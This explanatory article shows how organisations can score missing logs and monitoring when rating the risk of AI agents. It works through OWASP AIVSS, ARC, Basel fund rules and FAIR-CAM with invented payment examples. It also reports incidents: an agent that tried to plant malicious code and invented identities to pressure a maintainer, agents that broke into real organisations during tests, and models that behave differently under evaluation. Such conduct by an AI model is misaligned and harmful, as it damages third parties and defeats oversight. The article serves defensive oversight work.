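# Scoring Missing Oversight Visibility in AI Agents: Added Risk or Weaker Controls

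## What has to be decided

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that plans its own steps and acts through other systems, for example by sending messages, editing records or paying bills. An organisation that runs several agents will often give each one a risk score, which determines such things as who has to approve the agent and how much access it gets. Most of the score, as in older kinds of risk assessment, reflects how much damage the agent could do and what controls are in place to prevent it. Agents add a difficulty because their actions may leave a poor record, or a good record that nobody reads, and the assessor has to decide whether to score this as added risk or as weaker controls.

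Suppose two reviewers at one company score the same unlogged agent on a scale from 0 to 100 (the figures are invented). Both rate the danger at 50 before safeguards and accept that the safeguards, on paper, remove 80% of it, which leaves 10. The first reviewer adds 15 points for the missing logs and arrives at 25. The second adds no points. She reasons that some of the safeguards cannot work if nobody can see what the agent does, so she cuts the 80% to 60% and arrives at 20. If company policy requires a director's approval above 22, the agent needs approval under the first score but not the second. The reviewers agree on the facts about the agent but disagree about whether missing logs add risk or weaken the safeguards.

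Official guidance leaves room to score missing visibility either as an added risk or as a weaker control. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from six national cyber security agencies, lists poor visibility among the risks of agents, since agents can work faster than people can watch and their tools may operate outside the monitored boundary. It also lists logging and monitoring among the practices that reduce risk. At least one published scoring system, from the software security non-profit OWASP, treats "Agent Untraceability" as a core risk in its own right.

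### Risk before and after controls

Inherent risk is the expected harm from an agent before counting any controls, calculated as how often the harm would happen times how much harm it would do each time. Almost every organisation has some controls, so the number is always partly hypothetical. For ransomware, the FAIR Institute's *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds* suggests setting the probability of an attack in the next twelve months at 100% and multiplying it by the sum of the worst-case losses. This method is crude, but it produces a figure that other people can challenge.

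A control is anything that makes harm rarer or smaller, such as a permission limit, an approval step or an alert. The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM*, which describes a model of how controls reduce risk, defines the term just as broadly and includes indirect effects on the frequency or size of losses. Under this definition, staff, insurance and logs are all controls. Anyone who accepts it already partly agrees with the second reviewer, because a missing log then looks like a missing control.

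Control effectiveness is the fraction of inherent risk that the controls remove in practice. In an example from the FAIR Institute, access privileges block every unauthorised action when configured properly and none when misconfigured, so their effectiveness depends on how often misconfigurations occur and how long they last.

Residual risk is what remains. The glossary entry NIST's *residual risk*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has three slightly different wordings of the same idea: the risk left over once an organisation has applied its security measures. In the simplest scheme,

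residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − control effectiveness)

so controls that remove 80% of the risk leave a fifth of it. Some practitioners write the relation as a subtraction, as polisight, in *Foundation Series*, does. The two versions agree as long as the amount subtracted is the inherent risk times the effectiveness.

### A record, a reader and somebody who can act

Oversight visibility is the share of an agent's actions that leave a record someone could examine, live or afterwards, and the quality of those records. Monitoring is the examination of those records by a person or a program. Oversight also requires someone who understands what the records show and can act on it. An agent's actions can therefore be recorded without being monitored, or monitored by someone who has no power to intervene.

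*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "visibility" more broadly, to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, but it usefully distinguishes live monitoring from stored logs. It gives the analogy of a messaging app, where a filter can delete a harmful message as soon as it appears without the conversation being stored. Some cloud providers already sell access to language models with live checks for abuse and no lasting log of what the customer did. A reviewer who finds no stored logs therefore cannot conclude that an agent is unmonitored.

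Visibility can also be good while monitoring is poor. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI company Anthropic went back through 141,006 stored runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six that contained break-ins at three real organisations, the earliest in April. The transcripts had existed all along, but a form with a single box for "logging" would not have shown that monitoring was poor.

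The quality of logging is harder to judge than the quantity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool attached to the agent, inherits the agent's permissions, and approves payments without setting off an alert. Logging is already on, but it records every action under the trusted agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect.

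Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a review of past logs works only if the reviewers can identify what happened, and that live oversight works only if a person can step in before the damage occurs. They add that a second review can catch what a careless first reader missed, but doesn't help if the reader lacks the understanding to recognise the failure. They use "control" only for measures that work before or during operation and class after-the-fact review as oversight, whereas the FAIR Institute uses "control" more broadly. The broader usage is more convenient for scoring, because a score ought to count whatever lowers the harm, regardless of what it is called.

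### Four things a record can do

The most obvious use of a record is to help stop harm in progress. On the morning of 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. One agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and had invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The record helped staff cut the episode short, but the behaviour dated back to 25 July, and AISI concedes that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked it sooner than general monitoring did. By contrast, OpenAI did not notice its agent's break-in at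 the technology firm Hugging Face until well after others had contained it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

Keeping a record can also deter malicious acts. The FAIR Institute lists activity logging and auditing among the controls that make such acts less likely, but cautions that this generally works only on insiders such as employees and contractors. With an agent, the relevant insiders are the people who instruct it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a malicious insider who tells a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. A log that the agent can delete on request will not deter many people. It is much less clear whether any log restrains the agent itself. The agencies note that some models behave differently when they are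 under evaluation, but this does not show that routine logging makes an agent behave well.

Records can also reveal a broken control. In the three incidents that Anthropic found, the test machines were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and the instructions told the models they had no connection, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew until the transcripts revealed it. Anthropic accepts that watching the logs live would have helped them find the fault sooner. The value of earlier detection depends on how long the fault would otherwise last. By the FAIR Institute's arithmetic, a control that breaks once a year and stays broken for 36 days works about 91% of the time. If the fault is found and fixed in 7 days, the control works about 98% of the time.

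Finally, a record provides evidence about how risky the agent is. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues for visibility partly because it lets people evaluate whether their strategies for governing agents work. The FAIR Institute treats short log retention as a correctable source of uncertainty in risk measurement, which can be addressed, for instance, by keeping logs for 365 days instead of 90. It also holds that decision-makers can reasonably decide differently when a measurement is less certain, so they need to know how uncertain it is.

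Anthropic's later work is a good example of what evidence does on its own. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, a break-in from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic could then warn the affected organisation, which was useful, but otherwise the search only changed what people knew. It did not make the January break-in less harmful or the millions of uneventful transcripts any safer.

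Stopping harm, deterring it and exposing a broken control all change the harm itself, while evidence changes only what is known about it. The dispute between the two reviewers is largely about this difference. If a log matters because it prevents harm, its absence should be counted wherever the scheme counts prevention. If it also matters because the other numbers on the form are guesswork without it, the formula for residual risk has no obvious place to count that.

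Evidence about an agent often reduces harm, but only when somebody uses it to tighten a permission or withdraw the agent. Until that happens, the agent is as dangerous as it was before, and a score can reflect the change when it occurs.

### The payment agent

An example with invented figures shows the difference. A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Ten times a year the agent attempts a harmful payment, for example because a forged invoice has fooled it or somebody has misused it. A permission check stops 80% of these attempts, so two a year get through. Each of those costs €2,000 an hour until somebody stops it, up to a cap of €200,000, which it reaches after 100 hours, or just over four days.

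With no controls and nobody watching, the yearly loss is 10 × €200,000, or €2 million, which is the inherent risk. The permission check alone reduces the loss to €400,000, which is the formula with an effectiveness of 80%. If there is also a log, and a person who reads it and halts the payments after ten hours, each successful attempt costs €20,000 and the yearly loss falls to €40,000. Together, the controls remove 98% of the inherent risk.

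For the payment agent, an incident that took three days to notice and one hour to stop, roughly the AISI sequence, would cost €146,000, of which €144,000 would be lost before the alert. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, cites a slower case, in which an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June and Services Australia was notified on 10 September, 84 days later. The payment agent would have reached its cap on the fifth day. The 84 days are only an upper limit on how long OpenAI took to notice, because it may have detected the access before the notification.

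Each use of a record bears on a different number in the example:

- Stopping harm in progress shortens the hours for which the company loses money.
- Deterrence lowers the ten attempts, or at least the portion that people instigate.
- Exposing a broken control protects the 80%. If the permission check failed in January and nobody found out all year, ten attempts would get through instead of two.
- Evidence moves none of these. It tells the company whether ten was the right number to begin with.

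That last item can matter a great deal to whoever approves the agent. With the permission check alone, the loss is €160,000 if there are 4 attempts a year and €1.2 million if there are 30. A company with no logs may be unable to tell which figure applies to its agent, but logging would not change the number of attempts.

### The two rules

The choice, then, is between two ways of computing the score:

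- **Separate penalty:** work out the residual risk as usual, then add points, or apply a multiplier, for missing visibility.
- **Folded-in scoring:** add nothing, but lower the effectiveness of every control that depends on seeing what the agent does, then work out the residual risk.

The best short reason for the separate penalty is that nobody can check the inherent risk or the control effectiveness without records, so the residual score is less reliable than the same score for a well-logged agent and should reflect that. For the payment agent, this means adding a penalty because nobody knows whether there were 4 attempts or 30.

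The best short reason for treating missing visibility as weaker controls is that a log reduces harm only through the alerts, reviews and interventions that rely on it, and the scheme already has a place for those. The adjustment also grows with the stakes, because the formula multiplies it by the inherent risk. That fits Goli's view that an agent that summarises public documents does not need the same telemetry as one that can move money.

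A scheme can apply both rules at once, and a carelessly designed one may do so by accident. The same logging gap is then double counted, raising the score once as a penalty and again through weaker controls.

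## Scoring missing visibility as a separate penalty

The first reviewer's penalty of 15 points raised a residual score from 10 to 25. Multiplying by 2.5 would have given the same result, but the two methods give different results for agents with other residual scores. In an invented example, an unlogged agent that summarises public documents has a residual score of 2, and one that pays suppliers has a score of 20. Adding 15 points raises these scores to 17 and 35, while multiplying by 2.5 raises them to 5 and 50.

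With the added points, the summariser ranks above a well-logged agent that has a residual score of 16, which is hard to defend because the summariser can do so little harm. The multiplier avoids this problem, but it adds little to a low residual score, even when the score is low only because the controls look strong on paper. If the danger before controls is 50 and the owner claims that the controls remove 99% of it, the residual score is 0.5 and the multiplier raises it only to 1.25, even though nobody can check the 99% without logs.

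Both methods become awkward when the score is an amount of money. With only its permission check, the payment agent loses €400,000 a year. A multiplier of 1.5 for missing logs would make that €600,000, but the company would not lose the extra €200,000, because the €400,000 already assumes that nobody is monitoring the agent. Such a penalty expresses a policy about unlogged agents and shouldn't appear in a budget as an expected loss.

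### How AIVSS computes a score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) includes a penalty for poor visibility and publishes its arithmetic in full. The current version dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS scores one vulnerability at a time, as it occurs in a particular agent.

Scoring starts with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate the severity of a technical flaw from 0 to 10. A CVSS rating depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and how badly the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0, which AIVSS requires, rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. This matters for agents because a compromised agent can often reach many of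 them.

OWASP then adds an "agentic uplift", on the theory that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. Its example is a flaw that exposes a database. In a passive reporting tool the flaw is serious, but an agent with the same flaw could read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor. The formulas are:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (Factor_Sum / 10) × ThM

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor

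AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the uplift. The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the technical score and the maximum, and the other two terms determine how much of that gap the uplift covers.

The assessor scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1, and Factor_Sum is their total. The factors cover the agent's autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changes of identity, links to other agents and ability to modify itself. For Opacity, 0 means "full traceability" with deterministic logging, 0.5 means fragmented logs or black-box reasoning, and 1 means low visibility and no way to trace why the agent acted. The definitions of these levels don't cover whether anyone reads the logs.

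ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. Mitigation_Factor is 1.00 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial or have not been validated against realistic misuse, and 0.67 if they are strong and have been validated under real operating conditions. Assessors must use a Mitigation_Factor of 1.00 unless they can demonstrate better safeguards.

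Even the strongest safeguards can therefore lower the score by only 33%. OWASP calls the 0.67 floor provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments. A reviewer comparing scores over time should also check which version produced them. According to the training organisation SANS, the version unveiled in November 2025 used an average that included the CVSS base score, so its results are not comparable.

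### What the Opacity factor is worth

In OWASP's "cascading failures" case, an attacker sends a crafted message through a customer-facing agent and drives the agents behind it into error states. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1 and the ten factors add up to 8.0. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 2.25. With no credit for mitigation, the total is 9.35, which rounds to 9.4.

Suppose the company achieves full traceability, so Opacity falls from 1 to 0. Factor_Sum drops to 7.0, the uplift to 1.97 and the final score to 9.1. The old and new scores are both in the Critical band, which starts at 9.0, and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent. Full traceability would therefore make no difference to how urgently the company should treat this vulnerability under OWASP's instructions.

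Mitigation_Factor has a much larger effect than Opacity. If the same agent has strong, validated safeguards, its score is 9.35 × 0.67, or 6.3, which is Medium. If the safeguards are partial or nobody has validated them, the score is 9.35 × 0.83, or 7.8, which is High. An assessor who concludes that missing logs leave the safeguards unvalidated therefore adds 1.5 points, about five times what moving Opacity from 0 to 1 adds in the unmitigated case.

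With the default threat multiplier, the full Opacity factor adds (10 − CVSS) × 0.097 points before mitigation. That is 0.77 points at a CVSS score of 2.1 but only 0.06 at 9.4, so the penalty for being unable to see an agent shrinks as the technical flaw gets worse. The harm from undetected misuse usually grows with what the attacker can do, so the penalty tends to fall as the loss it is supposed to represent rises. The shrinking penalty does keep the score below 10, and it may not matter to an organisation that acts only on severity bands, since a flaw at 9.4 is Critical anyway.

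The table shows OWASP's ten worked cases recalculated with Opacity at 0 and everything else unchanged. It also summarises why OWASP scored Opacity at 1 in each case.

| Case | CVSS | AIVSS | AIVSS with Opacity 0 | Reason for Opacity 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 | 9.9 | Nobody outside can trace why the agent picked a tool |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 9.7 | 9.6 | Nobody can audit why the agent kept and used old credentials |
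| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 | 9.1 | Nobody can trace causes across the agents in real time |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 10.0 | 9.9 | Nobody outside can audit how the agent delegates tasks |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 9.3 | 9.0 | The attacker designs the deception to escape detection |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 8.9 | 8.4 | The agent cannot see the source and integrity of its context |
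| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 9.2 | 8.9 | Nobody can audit why the agent adopted a malicious goal |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 | The compromised library looks like the genuine one |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 8.3 | 7.8 | The logs are missing or wrong |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 7.1 | 6.3 | Outside monitoring does not reveal the change of goal |

Opacity is the only factor with the same value in all ten cases. Setting it to 0 in every case leaves their order unchanged and changes the band of only two (critical systems interaction and goal manipulation). The cases are illustrations, and an assessor of real agents may well find some that deserve a 0 or 0.5. But the worked cases don't show how to distinguish a well-monitored agent from an unmonitored one, as a visibility penalty should.

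The reasons also vary. Only the untraceability case is clearly about missing logs. In four of the others, nobody can explain the model's decision, and better logs may not fix that. A company could record every payment its agent makes, with the invoice and the approval, and still not know why the model trusted a forged invoice. The impersonation and supply chain cases concern an attacker's stealth, and the memory case concerns what the agent can see. A team that receives a 1 for Opacity cannot tell from the number whether it should repair its logging, choose a more interpretable model or worry about a stealthy attacker.

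### One logging gap can enter three times

Suppose the agent in the cascading failures case has strong safeguards, validated in a test, and complete logs. Its score is 6.1. The company then loses its logs and can no longer confirm that the safeguards work under real conditions. The assessor can respond in three places:

- **Opacity:** raising it from 0 to 1 brings the score to 6.3.
- **Mitigation_Factor:** raising it from 0.67 to 0.83 as well brings the score to 7.8.
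- **A finding of its own:** the assessor can also list "Agent Untraceability" separately, and OWASP's worked example of it has a final score of 8.3.

AIVSS scores opacity as a separate penalty, but its Mitigation_Factor works much like folded-in scoring. An assessor who fills in every field conscientiously will therefore apply both rules to the same gap. The problem does not appear in OWASP's own examples because they all set Mitigation_Factor to 1.00.

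The separate finding is well justified. A software fault that loses log entries can be repaired, and listing it makes someone responsible for repairing it. OWASP also describes real damage from untraceable actions, such as an investigation that never finds the root cause. It warns against averaging scores across findings, so the 8.3 does not affect the other vulnerability's score. But the company's risk register will still contain two High items that both reflect the same logging fault, and a manager who counts High items will count that fault twice.

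Another problem with the worked example for untraceability is that it uses one defect both to set the baseline and to justify the whole uplift. The CVSS score of 5.3 already reflects incomplete logs, which OWASP treats as a low-level loss of integrity. The factors then raise the score by 3.0 points, and the stated reasons for all eight non-zero factors concern logging or tracing. The Tools factor, for instance, is supposed to measure the breadth and power of the agent's tools, but it gets a 1 because the agent calls tools without leaving accurate records. Persistence is supposed to measure the agent's memory, but it gets a 0.5 because the gaps in the logs will last until someone fixes the defect. An agent with powerful tools might deserve the same scores for better reasons.

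### Missing human review as a property of the agent

Two frameworks from July 2026 penalise missing human review instead of missing logs, and both treat the lack of review as a characteristic of the agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. An agent gets a 1 on Autonomy if a human must be involved in every action, a 2 if it acts alone but a human can intervene, and a 3 if it operates with no real-time oversight. A 3 on any dimension makes the agent High risk.

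ARC also rates the agent's autonomy on a separate five-step scale. At the top level, L5, the user can only monitor the agent, and this rating is also enough by itself to make the agent High risk. The apparent double counting does no harm here because ARC takes the worst result instead of adding the results up. An agent that triggers the High tier twice therefore ends up in the same tier as one that triggers it once.

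Because the worst score sets the overall rating, visibility stops mattering once anything else scores a 3. ARC gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority", which the payment agent has, so the agent is High risk whether or not anybody watches it. (The framework's example profile of a transaction agent scores only 1 on that dimension and comes out as Medium, which is hard to reconcile with the rubric.) Liu and colleagues respond to the objection that their method is too restrictive by arguing that low-risk properties should never offset a high-risk one, and that early flags let developers build guardrails in time. This is a reasonable argument for catching dangerous agents, but the method gives the owner of an agent that is already High risk no reason to improve its oversight.

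ARC recommends logging and monitoring as controls only after it assigns a risk tier. Audit logs are among the controls for Low-risk agents and continuous monitoring is among those for High-risk agents, but neither is a scored dimension. Suppose an agent is High risk only because nobody oversees it in real time. If the company adds continuous monitoring by someone who can intervene, the Autonomy score falls to 2 at the next assessment and the agent may drop to Medium. ARC would then have counted the lack of human oversight as part of the agent's risk, and afterwards treated the same oversight as a control.

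Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, wrote their Degree of Autonomy framework for financial institutions. It multiplies an impact score, I, from 1 to 10, by an autonomy score, A, from 1 to 5, and then includes a score T for the agent's tools, capped at 20:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The highest possible R is 38. An agent scoring 28.5 or more is in Tier 1, the riskiest, and one scoring below 15.2 is in Tier 3. The autonomy score is 1 if someone approves every action, 3 if someone reviews the agent's aggregated action logs daily, and 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. This is better than AIVSS's Opacity factor in one respect, because logs lower the score only if someone reads them.

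The penalty also grows with the agent's impact. Moving from daily log review to no review adds 2.4 points for an agent with an impact of 2 and 12 points for one with an impact of 10. In the paper's simulated inventory, the "capital reporter" agent has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 4 and a risk score of 29.0, just inside Tier 1. A daily review of its logs would lower its autonomy to 3 and its score to 23.0, well inside Tier 2.

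However, the framework can count missing review twice. Its benchmark for an impact of 10 is direct write access to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so the absence of a human can raise I as well as A. Suppose reviewers rate the payment agent's impact at 8 for the sums it handles, and its tools give it a T of 5.5 (both figures are invented). With nobody reviewing its actions, A is 5 and R is 26.2, which puts it in Tier 2. If the reviewers raise the impact to 10 because no human confirms the payments, R becomes 32.2 and the agent moves into Tier 1, even though neither the agent nor its oversight has changed.

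Narayanan and Nagaraj require logging rather than scoring it. Every action must leave a structured event in a tamper-evident log that the risk staff can read without going through the business unit. Because no agent may operate without this log, they don't have to decide how many points a missing one is worth. Many organisations couldn't apply such a rule to their existing agents straight away, but it is a sensible choice for agents that can move money.

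Both frameworks include human review in what they present as the agent's own risk, but human review is a control and doesn't belong in inherent risk. If the night shift that reads the payment agent's logs goes home, the agent's autonomy score rises although the agent has not changed. This is tolerable in a scheme that only assigns a tier. But if a company uses the tier as its inherent risk and also lowers its rating of control effectiveness because nobody reviews the agent, it counts the missing review twice.

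### The case for a penalty

Despite these defects, there is a good case for some kind of penalty, because it makes the problem visible. A director who sees "15 points: no logs" knows what is wrong and whom to ask about it. The second reviewer's method combines the same concern with a dozen other judgements in one estimate of control effectiveness, so the director can't see it separately. AIVSS loses some of this advantage because its primary output is the final number and recording the parts is optional.

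A penalty is also simple to apply. An assessor can usually find out in an afternoon whether an agent keeps logs, but estimating how much weaker each control is without them takes expertise and data that a small organisation may lack. Two assessors are also more likely to agree on whether logs exist, which matters when the score determines who must approve an agent.

One argument for a separate penalty is that it gives an agent's owner, who can add logging, a reason to do so. If an opaque agent gets the same score as a transparent one, its owner saves the cost of logging. The owner may even benefit from opacity, because a reviewer who sees no incidents may assume there were none.

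Banking regulation has a severe version of this idea. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision, including how much of its own capital a bank must hold against its investments. The bank multiplies each investment by a risk weight, and the basic minimum is 8% of the result, so a weight of 100% on €1 million requires €80,000 of capital. A bank that buys a share in an investment fund has much the same problem as the agent's assessor, because the risk depends on holdings the bank may be unable to see.

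The Basel Committee's *Equity investments in funds* sets out three ways to risk-weight a bank's investment in a fund. If the bank has sufficient and frequent information about the fund's holdings, verified by an independent third party, it weights each holding as if it owned it directly. If the bank lacks that information, it may use the fund's mandate, which limits what the fund can buy, and must assume that the fund has invested as much as the mandate allows in the assets with the highest capital requirements. If neither approach is feasible, the risk weight is 1,250%.

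Suppose a bank invests €1 million in a fund with no borrowing, whose holdings all have a risk weight of 20%. If the bank can see the holdings, it needs €16,000 of capital. If it relies on a third party to calculate the weights, the Basel text requires multiplying them by 1.2, which raises the capital to €19,200. If the bank knows only that the fund's mandate allows corporate bonds of any rating, the weight is 150% and it needs €120,000. Under the fall-back approach, it needs €1 million, the entire value of the investment, although the fund's holdings are the same in every case.

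The Basel Committee's *Capital requirements for banks' equity investments in funds* (2013) explains that the approaches become more conservative to give banks "appropriate incentives" to manage these risks better. The summary in the Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 266* adds that the hierarchy is meant to promote due diligence by banks and transparent reporting by funds. These are statements of purpose from years before the rule took effect in 2017, not evidence that funds disclosed more as a result. That effect is plausible, though, because a fund that wants banks' money has a reason to show them its holdings.

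Three features of the Basel rule are worth copying. Its harsh weight replaces the missing estimate instead of being added to it, so the rule does not count the same missing information twice. It offers a middle option for partial information, which a company could adapt by scoring an unlogged payment agent on the worst outcome its permissions allow. It also counts information only after someone independent has verified it.

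The incentive is also much stronger than in most agent scoring schemes. A bank saves capital on every euro it moves out of the fall-back category. In AIVSS, the owner of the agent in the tool misuse case could pay for complete traceability and the score would stay at 9.9. A fixed penalty with an approval threshold also gives many owners little incentive to improve visibility. If the penalty is 15 points and scores above 22 require a director's approval, the penalty affects approval only for agents with residual scores above 7 and up to 22. Agents with lower residual scores don't need the director's approval even with the penalty, and those with higher scores need it even with perfect logs.

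An incentive also has to reach someone who can respond to it. If an outside vendor controls the logs, the penalty falls on the customer's agent rather than on the vendor. The penalty can still work if the customer can demand better logs or buy another product, roughly as a bank can choose between funds, but it achieves little if the customer has signed a five-year contract.

### Logs that nobody reads

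The serious objection to a penalty is that owners will remove it the easiest way, by switching on logging and doing nothing else. If nobody reads the logs, the payment agent still loses €400,000 a year, the same as without logs, but the first reviewer's 15 points disappear. AIVSS has this weakness too, since complete logging can bring Opacity to 0 even if nobody reads the entries.

Investigators can use an unread log after an incident, as Anthropic did when it found old break-ins in stored transcripts, so it is fair to remove a small part of the penalty when logging starts. Removing the whole penalty is a mistake, and may even make matters worse if the company spends its money on storage and then believes it has dealt with the problem.

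The reviewer could fix this by tying the penalty to how well the monitoring performs in tests. The company could submit ten harmless test payments that look like the results of forged invoices, without warning the people who watch the agent, and count how many they halt within ten hours. If they halt eight, and real attempts follow the same pattern, eight in ten of the payments that pass the permission check would cost €20,000 each and the other two would cost €200,000 each. With two such payments a year, the expected loss would be €112,000, compared with €40,000 if the monitoring caught everything and €400,000 if nobody monitored the agent. The reviewer could then remove most of the 15 points, and restore them if the team fails a later test or stops testing.

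Companies don't have to design every test themselves. OWASP publishes a separate standard with a confusingly similar name, AISVS, which lists testable security controls for AI systems. A scoring scheme could require an agent to pass the relevant checks before reducing its score, much as a bank needs independent verification before it can use a fund's account of its own holdings.

This repair answers the objection, but it also weakens the case for keeping the penalty separate. Halting eight out of ten test payments measures how well a control works. Together with the permission check, monitoring of that quality reduces the payment agent's inherent loss from €2 million to €112,000, a control effectiveness of 94.4%. The company could enter that figure directly in the formula for residual risk without converting it into points. If it does both, one test result changes the score twice. The penalty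 serves a separate purpose only when nobody has run the test. The company then has no measurement to enter and needs a default severe enough that the owner would rather obtain one.

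## Scoring visibility as part of how well controls work

The second reviewer cut the effectiveness of the agent's safeguards from 80% to 60% because of the missing logs. The weak point in her method is that she estimated the 60% for all the safeguards together. To defend it, she would have to assess what each safeguard could still do without records. An alert for unusual payments stops working altogether, while a permission check like the payment agent's is unaffected at first because it blocks a payment whether or not anybody logs the attempt.

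*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies logging, along with identity systems and shared records, as a "foundational control", meaning one that provides infrastructure for other controls. On this view, a reviewer credits a log with no effectiveness of its own and treats a missing log as a weakness in each control that relied on it.

The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM™)* (2025) sets out such dependencies in much more detail. It extends FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method that breaks risk down into how often losses happen and how large they are. FAIR-CAM classifies controls by how they affect those two quantities and gives each control function a unit of measurement. A reviewer can then replace a judgement like "80% down to 60%" with a calculation.

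### What detection requires

FAIR-CAM divides detection into three functions:

- **Visibility**, measured by the probability that the records contain the necessary information.
- **Monitoring**, measured by the time between reviews.
- **Recognition**, or telling harmful activity from normal activity, measured by the probability of getting this right.

Detection fails if any of the three is missing, and response depends on detection, because nobody can stop a payment they don't know about. A log that nobody reads therefore earns no credit. Without reviews, the loss always reaches its maximum before anyone responds, however complete the log is.

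Recognition may well be the hardest part with agents. The FAIR Institute contrasts a burst of password guessing, which is clearly an attack, with a remote login from another country, which might look suspicious only because it happens after hours and has never happened before. A forged invoice from a regular supplier is more like the login. Wan concedes in *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM* that there is no firm rule for when an agent's decision counts as a deviation, and that it isn't enough for somebody to disagree with the decision. A company has to define which payments count as harmful before it can say that its staff recognise 80% of them.

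One defect should lower only one of the three numbers. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent that left full logs, but the logs attributed an attacker's payments to the agent's trusted identity. A reviewer could call this poor visibility, because the logs don't show who acted, or poor recognition, because the entries look normal. It fits FAIR-CAM's definition of poor visibility better, since the necessary information is missing. Lowering both numbers would reintroduce double counting within the effectiveness calculation.

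### The loss from a harmful payment

In the payment agent's invented figures, a harmful payment costs €2,000 an hour, up to €200,000. Suppose that staff review the records every 2 hours, recognise 80% of the harmful payments that the records capture, and need 1 hour to stop one. A payment can begin at any point between two reviews, so it waits 1 hour on average. A detected payment therefore runs for 2 hours and costs €4,000, while an undetected one costs the full €200,000. If V is visibility and R is recognition,

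expected loss per harmful payment = V × R × €4,000 + (1 − V × R) × €200,000

With 90% visibility, the chance of detection is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the expected loss per payment is €58,880. With 30% visibility, the chance of detection falls to 24% and the expected loss rises to €152,960. Two harmful payments a year get past the permission check, so the yearly loss is about €118,000 with 90% visibility and €306,000 with 30%.

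The next table also varies how often staff review the records. Control effectiveness is the combined effect of the permission check and the monitoring, measured against the inherent risk of €2 million.

| Visibility | Time between reviews | Loss per harmful payment | Loss per year | Control effectiveness |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 2 hours | €58,880 | €118,000 | 94.1% |
| 90% | 1 day | €74,720 | €149,000 | 92.5% |
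| 90% | 1 week | €158,000 | €316,000 | 84.2% |
| 90% | No reviews | €200,000 | €400,000 | 80.0% |
| 30% | 2 hours | €152,960 | €306,000 | 84.7% |

Good logs read once a week are worth slightly less than poor logs read every two hours. This is because an event involving the payment agent takes 100 hours to reach its maximum loss (the FAIR Institute calls this time "event velocity"), so many of the payments that a weekly review finds have already reached that maximum. Reviewing logs daily instead of weekly saves about €167,000 a year, but reviewing them every two hours saves only another €32,000.

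The table also shows that reporting effectiveness alone can make a large increase in loss look small. When effectiveness drops from 94.1% to 84.7%, the company loses 2.6 times as much money. A director should see the residual loss next to the percentage.

The calculation assumes that staff have only one chance to recognise each harmful payment. If they miss payments at random because they are tired or rushed, a later review may catch what an earlier one missed. With an independent 80% chance of recognition at every review, the expected loss at 90% visibility falls to about €24,500. If they miss forged invoices because they don't know what a forgery looks like, further reviews won't help, and €58,880 is the better estimate. Manheim and Homewood's distinction between careless and uncomprehending reviewers therefore changes the expected loss by about €34,000 per harmful payment.

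### What the percentage covers

A visibility percentage is meaningful only if the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The FAIR Institute gives the example of a camera that completely covers one of a building's four entrances, so visibility across all entrances is only 25%. Similarly, a company may log every attack of one kind against one web application but have no logs for its other applications.

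The rule matters for agents because an owner will naturally quote the share of actions that the agent logs, and harm may not be spread evenly across actions. In another invented example, the payment agent makes 10,000 payments a year. It logs the 9,000 that go to established suppliers but not the 1,000 that go to new suppliers through a separate bank portal, so the owner can truthfully report 90% visibility. But fraudsters often need the company to pay a new account, so perhaps seven in ten harmful payments go through the portal. Visibility of harmful payments is then 30%, and the expected loss is €152,960 rather than €58,880.

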